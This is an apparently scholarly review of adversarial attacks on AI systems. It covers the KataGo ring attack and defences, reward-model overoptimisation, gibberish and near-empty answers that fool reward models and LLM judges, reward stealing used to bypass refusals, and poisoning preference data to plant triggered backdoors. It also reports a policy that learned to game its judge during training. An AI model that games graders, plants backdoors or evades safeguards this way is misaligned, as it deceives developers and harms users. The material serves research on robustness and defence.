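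People can carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trap against FineArt, a closed program made by Tencent. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had not trained against.

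### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions based on the ring attack as starting points for a small fraction of its training games, initially 0.08%. By May 2023, KataGo with 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the hardened network, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

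Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of the others, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest attacker. For the second, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

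The table gives the results of attackers trained after each defence was in place. The last column also counts the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-ring "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
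| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. The figure for the transformer is high because that program trained only briefly. Adapting the original attacker to it took about 410 processor-days, while training the program itself took 563. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so convolution cannot fully explain the vulnerability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the ring attacker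 against a network that combines convolution with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable.

After the nine-round defence, the final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to attackers it had trained against, but the defence failed against new attackers. They found rings that KataGo misjudged, with a different size, location or set of stones inside. To a person these variations look alike and are equally easy to answer, but KataGo's training on some of them did not generalise to the rest. Training against each variation separately would take a lot of computation, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

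The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker from outside the series won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stalled. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. KataGo's developers had devoted well under 1% of its games to the problem, so their version tested the method only mildly. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and proposed using more efficient search methods to build a much larger collection of attacks. They also proposed training against a varied population of opponents, since a program that plays only against itself may never discover rings.

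### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary play. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, but said he could not be confident of winning consistently even on those terms. The weakness may have persisted, though. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat top Go programs by deliberately playing like someone who cannot play. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people had copied the method from weak programs and that it could work even after giving the machine nine stones. His claims are an expert's account rather than a measured win rate.

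Other games show the same gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched when they played each other, but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That test was run only once per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In cooperative games, an attacker can ruin the result by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about its partner's skill. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a search that rules out such sabotage. In the two-cook kitchen game Overcooked, a policy earned 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner found by this search, because it depended on its partner behaving the same way it did.

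Methods that find failures with less compute could help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. It does not produce an opponent that can steer a game into those situations.

### What carries over to language models

Language models have the same gap between average and worst-case performance. The Go results show that an attacker can exploit this gap without being capable in general, and that an attack found with a machine's help may be simple enough for a person to reuse. Tests against old attacks can also mislead. By 2023, KataGo had an excellent record against the original ring attacker, but that did not predict its results against an attacker trained against the new version. Developers who patch a language model need to test it against attackers who have had time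 to work on the patch.

Language models are harder to defend than Go programs in some ways. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off between safe play and good play, since both have the same goal. A language model that refuses more requests may resist more attacks, but it will also turn away legitimate users. Attackers can also type almost anything into a language model, whereas in Go they are limited to legal moves. On the other hand, a company can put filters around a language model, limit queries or close an account. The ring attacker played about a million training games. A company might notice that much activity on its service, but could not see it if the attacker ran a copy of the model.

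Go also has a clear winner, whereas someone has to judge whether a model's answer is harmful and would be useful to an attacker. A 97% win rate at Go is therefore not comparable to a 97% success rate for jailbreaks. Because no person rates the moves, these experiments have no learned reward model to fool or preference data to poison.

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to RLHF is that the robots, KataGo and the transformer program all learned through self-play, which standard RLHF does not use. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause of the ring weakness. The experiments still show that an exact reward and superhuman skill are not enough for robustness, but the ring weakness may come from a training method that most language models do not share.

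*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) brings the test closer to language models by attacking models that predict chess moves one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. One of its attackers always plays the legal move after which the model is most likely to answer with an illegal move. The rules of chess still determine whether the model has failed, so scoring remains exact.

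## Experiments on fooling reward models

The result of a Go game is exact, but a reward model's score is only an estimate, and an attacker can look for its errors. Casper and colleagues pointed out that many different reward models can fit the same human comparisons. Suppose that in every comparison the longer answer was also the more informative one. A reward model that counted words would predict people's choices as well as one that measured information, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The two models would give different scores to a long answer that contained no information. A search for high scores tends to find such answers, because their scores exceed their quality the most.

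### How far a policy can push a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from over-optimising against a reward model grows. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used most of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

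As a policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose, levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gain in true reward was then close to

d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

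d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence. At 25 nats the gain is zero, and further optimisation makes the policy worse than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

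Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true quality mainly to policies producing answers outside the range on which the reward model had trained, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops holding. Random noise in the score cannot explain the fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, selecting for a higher score still raises true quality, but by less than the score rises. With equal variances, a score 10 points higher corresponds to quality 5 points higher on average.

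The KL penalty did not fix this. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, it had an effect similar to stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, policies had about the same true reward with or without the penalty, though the researchers cautioned that this could depend on the training settings. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for policies that could.

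Direct preference methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

More preference data delays it, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they proved that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly

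σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons made on one prompt carry over to another. Once the drift K passes log M, more of it cannot raise the ceiling, and the policy risks overoptimising. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift. The experiments again used a model instead of people as the judge, in this case a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the best reward achieved, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The result gives developers a limit on drift, but an attacker can ignore it.

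### Searching for answers on which reward models disagree

Gao and colleagues' policies ran into reward-model errors as a by-product of training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to look for them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model and a second one as a check. The language model gets the highest reward for answers that the target scores above its average for ordinary answers and the second model scores very low. The idea is that two reward models are unlikely to make the same mistake, so an answer whose two scores differ sharply is probably a bad one that has fooled the target.

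Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading open reward models and had four people compare the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, without telling them which method produced each answer. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer higher than the ordinary one but people judged it worse. The success rate was 100% against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with about 50 comparisons for each. Replacing words with synonyms and training a policy against the target for too long succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time. Policies trained for too long often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

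Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, and attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly. An attacker who cannot get scores from a company's private reward model would therefore gain little by practising this method on an open one.

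Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning sign only in extreme cases. In a test with a simulated judge, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality among a policy's ordinary answers, but a strong negative one (−0.70) among the attacker's answers. Penalising all disagreement during training would therefore mostly add noise. The method also misses any answer that fools both models, which could easily happen if they were trained on similar data.

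### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a language model, and reinforcement learning mostly explores text close to what a model already writes, so the attacker's answers stay readable. The Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), from Zhang and colleagues, searches beyond readable text by scrambling the attacker's output before the reward model receives it.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which an attacker model writes an ordinary answer, a fixed rule converts its tokens into other text, and the reward model scores the result. They tried two rules. In vocabulary switching, the attacker and the reward model come from different model families, and the rule looks up the attacker's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, where the same number stands for a different piece of text. In vocabulary shuffling, the two models share a vocabulary, and the rule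 replaces tokens according to a fixed random mapping. The attacker trains only on the scores and learns which of its sentences turn into high-scoring gibberish.

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of whether reward models prefer the best of several answers. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real users and tested it on 100 others, with eight answers per prompt. They repeated the experiment on a related reward model built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

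| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Attack with vocabulary switching | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack with vocabulary shuffling | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

On the Llama-based model, the shuffled gibberish scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that size means people would prefer the GPT-5 answer only about once in 260 billion comparisons. The gibberish consisted of repeated code fragments, scraps of several languages and stray punctuation, so any reader would have preferred GPT-5's answers.

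The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model does not give high scores for strangeness alone. Scrambling alone did not work either, as the attacker's shuffled answers averaged −18.15 before training and almost never beat GPT-5. The high scores came from the search, and they also depended on answer length. When Zhang and colleagues cut the vocabulary-switching answers to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average stayed below GPT-5's. It was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at the full 2,048. A limit on answer length would have stopped these particular answers, though an attacker could presumably train again under the new limit.

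RewardBench 2 did not reveal the weakness because it compares answers that a language model might plausibly write. The benchmark's top-ranked model had learned to rank such answers well, but that skill does not determine how it scores text that no one would write.

### Why the attack ran without a KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues left out the KL penalty because an attacker who only wants a high score has no reason to stay close to ordinary text. A developer training a policy would normally include it. Some illustrative arithmetic, not taken from the experiment, indicates how much protection the penalty might give.

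Suppose a developer trains a policy against the Llama-based reward model with λ = 0.05, and the policy already writes answers that score as well as GPT-5's. Each nat of KL divergence then subtracts 0.05 points from the training objective. Switching to the shuffled gibberish would raise the reward by 26.3 points, enough to offset 26.3 / 0.05 = 526 nats, or 0.26 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. The policy could therefore make each token only about 1.3 times as probable, on average, as the starting model does. A policy that wrote the same gibberish every time would need the starting model to predict each token with a probability of about 77%. The switch would therefore raise the training objective only if the gibberish were almost as predictable to the starting model as ordinary text.

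Random tokens would fail this test. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a fixed random string uses about 11.8 nats per token, or some 24,000 nats in all, which is about 46 times the budget. But TOMPA's gibberish is repetitive, and language models predict repetition well. If a 40-token fragment used 10 nats per token and its repetitions used almost none, the whole answer would use about 400 nats and pass the test.

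The KL penalty therefore makes this kind of collapse less likely without ruling it out. Training can reinforce the gibberish only if the policy writes it, and an ordinary policy almost never writes anything like that. The value of λ also matters a great deal, and its effect depends on the scale of the scores. The algorithm Zhang and colleagues used rescales scores within each group of answers, so a penalty of 0.05 in their code would not correspond to the one in this example.

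### Near-empty answers that fool model judges

Many developers use a general language model as a grader, giving it written instructions instead of training it on human comparisons. Because the grader reads the text it grades, that text can influence its verdict.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a short phrase that would raise a judge's grade for any text they attached it to. They built the phrase word by word, each time keeping the word that raised the average grade most, and used only FlanT5-xl, a small open model, for the search. The phrases could also make Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which the search had not used, give top marks whatever the quality of the text. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool than judges that graded one text at a time. These judges are old, and their failure is not evidence about current ones,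 but the experiment showed that an attacker may not need any access to the judge.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a policy discovered such a weakness during training. The researchers were training it on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped attempting the questions and was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge marked as correct. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, considers this weakness particularly dangerous in training because the policy can find and exploit it on its own.

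Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on ten responses with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases in several languages. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. GPT-o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. The stronger judges did worse elsewhere. On a set of open-ended questions, for example, GPT-o1 accepted one of the stock phrases 10.8% of the time.

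The effect of such a rate on training depends on how hard the questions are. A policy gains from giving empty responses only if the judge accepts them more often than the policy's honest attempts succeed. A judge that accepts 60% of empty responses can ruin training on most hard questions. If it accepts 1%, the damage should be limited to questions the policy almost never answers correctly, although those are often the ones a developer most wants it to learn.

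Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's instructions, so that it saw only the response and the reference answer, helped substantially. Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong. The retraining data did not include the ten test responses, yet the retrained judges almost never accepted them on the general questions, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders. On the open-ended questions, the larger judge accepted some of them about 5% of the time.

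### Copying the reward from a model's answers

An attacker may not need a reward model's scores. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives an answer's reward, as in DPO, so a model's behaviour contains information about the reward it was trained on. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this to build an imitation of the safety reward.

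Qian and colleagues collected the answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model, gave to harmful requests. They trained a small scoring model to distinguish these answers from a second language model's, while training the second model to earn higher scores. As the second model improved, the scoring model had to draw finer distinctions, and it ended up giving high scores to safe answers and low scores to harmful ones. Then, as the target model wrote an answer, the researchers adjusted its next-token probabilities to favor lower scores, which moved the text away from what the scoring model rated as safe.

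The attack got past refusals about 85% of the time on the model whose answers it had copied. The same scoring model also worked against other models, with success rates of 86% to 91% on Llama 3.1 70B, 49% to 61% on Qwen2.5 14B, 27% to 38% on Gemma 2 27B, and 15.5% to 18.7% on GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases, so answers that neither refused nor helped also counted. The results were weaker when a GPT model rated the severity of each answer from 1 to 5. On one set of requests, the average was 3.0 for Llama 3.1 8B but about 1.2 for Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o.

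The scoring model is also probably not a copy of any developer's reward. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, just as many can explain the same comparisons. The attack transferred between models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, which presumably did not share a reward model, so the scoring model may have learned a general difference between refusing and complying. It would still be useful to an attacker in that case.

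### Which graders an outsider can reach

Reward stealing is an attack on policies that requires the target's token probabilities at every step. Anyone can get these for an open model, but the attack matters less there because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. A closed model is exposed only if its API reveals the probabilities, which the company can prevent. GPT-4o's API revealed them for the most likely tokens.

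Adv-RM and TOMPA need many scores from the reward model they attack. TOMPA's attacker used 512 at each training step. Outsiders can get these scores from open reward models but rarely from a company's private one, so the company's own researchers are best placed to attack it. The policy being trained also receives many scores as a normal part of training.

Model judges are more exposed, because they often grade text from people who have a stake in the result. Raina and colleagues pointed to judges that mark exams and rank models on benchmarks. A student or a company could add a phrase found by testing another model, or try a nearly empty answer, without querying the judge first. Judges that moderate content face the same problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an attack in which emojis disrupt how the judge splits a text into tokens, and cheerful ones also push the verdict towards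 "harmless". How well these methods work against the judges of late 2026 is an open question. Even a low success rate could be worth an attacker's effort, since fooling a judge with a fixed phrase takes a single submission.

### Training reward models on attacks

Developers can use the same attacks to repair their reward models. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of Adv-RM's answers to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the new attack answers to the data, and trained again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before they began to exploit it, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for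 ordinary RLHF. Adding many more attack answers made the final policy worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike.

The new attackers in each round could adapt, which makes this a better test than replaying old attacks. But they all used the same search method and wrote readable text. The Go experiments suggest that a different kind of attacker would find other exploits.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. They took 100 prompts on which all their reward models preferred the right answer. For each prompt, they edited the rejected answers step by step until one outscored the right answer or 512 steps had passed. Some edits were crude, such as swapped letters and repeated words. Others were tokens chosen using the reward model's weights,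 or plausible replacement words suggested by a separate language model. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers to test whether the score rose.

Training against one kind of edit often helped against other kinds, but gave little protection against inserted sentences. A combination of methods worked best overall. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter reward model with and without the combination.

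| Attack | Success without adversarial training | Success with combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen using the weights | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word replacements | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The attack that replaces words with plausible alternatives needs only the reward model's scores, and it still nearly always succeeded after the training, though it took more steps. Each step tested 256 candidate edits, and the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83, or from roughly 12,000 scored candidates to 21,000. The extra queries matter if someone limits or charges for them, but hardly at all if the attacker has a copy of the reward model. Counting these attacks as successes also assumes that a rejected answer is still the worse one after dozens of word changes, which is a safer assumption for swapped letters than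 for plausible new words.

Adversarially training the reward model had a small positive effect on RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B policies against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained against the more robust reward models drifted less per token from the starting model, and least with the strongest adversarial training. This would be expected if those reward models gave fewer undeservedly high scores, since a policy benefits from moving away from the starting model only where the gain in reward exceeds the KL penalty.

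A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the policies on about 1,800 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference was statistically significant at both penalty strengths. The robust reward models picked the preferred answer on standard tests no more accurately than the ordinary one, and the most heavily trained ones did slightly worse on held-out comparisons. Their advantage appeared only once a policy had optimised against them, so benchmark accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

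## Experiments on poisoning human feedback

The attacks in the previous section relied on finding errors that ordinary training had left in a reward model. An attacker who can poison the preference data can instead introduce errors deliberately. Some poisoned models misbehave regardless of the prompt. Others have a backdoor, meaning they misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual word, so they seem normal to a tester who does not know the trigger.

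The attackers in these experiments have very different amounts of control. The standard attacker is a hostile annotator. Stronger attackers also study the whole dataset, write the answers themselves or run the training software. The weakest is a customer who can only type prompts and vote on the answers.

### A hostile annotator

Rando and Tramèr simulated a hostile annotator by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. For each comparison, a person had tried to draw out harmful behaviour and then marked the less harmful of two answers. Rando and Tramèr added a secret word to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They then ran the whole RLHF process on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

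The reward model was easy to corrupt. Trained on clean data, it scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced its accuracy on triggered prompts to about 44%. Poisoning 5% reduced it to about 28%, and more poison made little difference. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 75% even at a poisoning rate of 10%, so a developer who tested the reward model only on such prompts would not have noticed the poisoning.

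The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor appeared in it only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Lower poisoning rates failed partly because the reward model trained on 0.5% poisoned data had mostly lost its preference for safe answers without gaining a strong preference for harmful ones. Its 44% accuracy was close to chance, whereas a full reversal of its preferences would have lowered accuracy to about 25%.

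In the formula for the optimal policy, the share of harmful answers grows with the gap between the rewards for harmful and safe answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 1 and the policy starts out giving harmful answers to 2% of triggered prompts. If the poisoned reward model scores those answers 1 point above safe ones, ideal training raises the share to about 5%. If the gap is 5 points, the share rises to about 75%. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap widened as they poisoned more data.

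The second training stage also limits a malicious annotator's influence, because the policy has to generate a harmful answer before the reward model can reinforce it, and it sees the trigger only on the poisoned share of prompts. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate dishonest labels because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement among annotators.

Some variations lowered the threshold. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when policy optimisation ran over the prompts twice, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, but that backdoor worked poorly on other subjects.

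When the general attack succeeded, the trigger unlocked harmful answers on subjects that the poisoned examples had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not have this effect. RLHF is useful for safety because it can learn a general rule from limited examples, and the same ability let it learn the attacker's rule here. The attack assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for policy optimisation and never checks the labels.

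### Attackers who can study the whole dataset

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an attack with a less conspicuous goal, making answers longer, which costs customers more because many providers charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, only reverses preference labels. It first finds comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, then keeps those in which a clean reward model scores the two answers almost equally, so that reversing the label does little damage to safety training. From these it reverses the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

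A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the poisoned data averaged 86 tokens per answer, compared with 63 for a model trained on clean data, and its answer was longer on 73% of prompts. When the same number of labels were instead reversed at random, among pairs in which the shorter answer had been preferred, the trained model's answer was longer on 57% of prompts and its safety suffered more.

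In a backdoor version of the attack, the researchers reversed labels only on questions containing the word "How". The poisoned model's answer was then longer than the clean model's on 70.15% of questions with the trigger and 54.37% of questions without it. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the poisoning also changed answers to questions without it. On those questions, the average answer grew from 62 tokens to 71, and the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a developer might well have noticed.

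With DPO, poisoned data has to pass through only one training stage. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested whether this makes DPO easier to attack. They used the same Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr and three models with about 7 billion parameters. When they picked comparisons at random, added a trigger and reversed the labels, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about as much as with the two-stage method. RLHF's extra stage therefore cannot fully explain its resistance to random poisoning.

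An attacker who chose which comparisons to poison needed far fewer than one who poisoned them at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on the clean data, ranked the comparisons by how strongly this model agreed with the human label, and reversed the labels of the highest-ranked ones. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B, poisoned with the top 0.5% of comparisons, scored 3.42 after five passes through the data. Random poisoning needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43. The result depends on long training. After two passes, the model poisoned with selected comparisons scored 2.09 and a randomly poisoned one scored 1.99.

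The attacker also has to know which model the developer will train. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, while the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%. Rando and Tramèr had gained little against a reward model by choosing the most harmful conversations, which led Pathmanathan and colleagues to suspect that two-stage training resists carefully selected poisoned data better than DPO does.

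The trigger mattered more than the choice of which labels to reverse. To make a model harmful on prompts without the trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the labels even when they chose the most influential ones, which had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. They considered such rates impractical for a real attacker and concluded that developers should check prompts for tampering.

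### Attackers who write the training examples

Collecting comparisons is expensive, so many developers download public datasets, whose contributors may be able to write the answers as well as label them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to praise or criticise a chosen company or group. They had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the target in the desired tone, then created pairs that marked the rewritten answers as preferred. They added 3,500 of these pairs to a collection of 349,000 from Reddit (a poisoning rate of 1%) and 2,000 to a collection of 44,000 from Anthropic. The attack had no trigger, and they also used some of the poisoned answers in supervised fine-tuning.

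The policy then trained for three rounds. In each round, it generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained to imitate the one the poisoned reward model scored highest. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested 24 attacks, combining six targets, two tones and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common with each round and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a favourable tone, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, often where the target had nothing to do with the question, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a subtler version. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five attacks they stayed at 3% of answers or below.

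In these experiments, every attack succeeded if the model wrote the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, at least one of 32 answers contains the mention on about 82% of prompts, so the reward model can usually select one. If the model wrote the mention in 0.1% of answers, the reward model could select one on only 3% of prompts. An annotator who can corrupt the reward model but not the policy's starting point would have this difficulty unless the model already mentions the target often.

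Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared the vulnerability of 21 open models. They poisoned 3% of the comparisons with answers that mentioned a brand or a political topic, added a short everyday question as a trigger, and trained each model with DPO. The trigger increased the frequency of these mentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B, so a result for one model is a poor predictor of the result for another. The effect did not vary consistently with model size. It grew from 8 points at half a billion parameters to 78 points at 14 billion in the Qwen-2.5 family, but fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 points at 13 billion in Llama 2.

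The wording of the trigger also made a large difference. On Llama 3 8B, the everyday question raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points, while a single out-of-place word raised them by 97. The stronger trigger would be easier for a developer to spot in the data. In another test, where the attack degraded the answers, paraphrases of the everyday question still set off a weaker version of the backdoor.

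In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues used the current year as the trigger. They poisoned comparisons whose prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. When the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which had never appeared in training, the score was 28 to 32. A backdoor of this kind could stay inactive in every test before a model's release and activate afterwards.

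Fu and colleagues fitted a curve in which each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of the mention by a constant. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the constant is about 4.2. The fitted frequency is 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 4.5% at 3%. The curve gives little support for their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, because the fitted frequency at a rate of 0.1% is only 0.07%. For some other models and topics, the fitted frequency exceeds 100% within the tested range of poisoning rates, so the curve can only be a rough guide.

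In *PoisonBench*, the model often wrote what the attacker wanted, but a later test with the same method was less successful. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs to make a model express a negative view of AI whenever a certain subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models had learned the preference in the poisoned pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. DPO compares two given answers, and a model can rank the poisoned one above the other while still giving most of its probability to other answers.

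Models trained without human preferences are still at risk of backdoors. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a jailbreak trigger in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers, so there is no reward model to corrupt.

### A hostile training platform

Many developers run RLHF with third-party software, such as the open-source library TRL, which has had more than 8 million downloads. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical platform that searches each customer's preference data for examples on a subject the attacker cares about and reverses their labels. Customers working on other subjects would get normal results, which would help the platform avoid suspicion.

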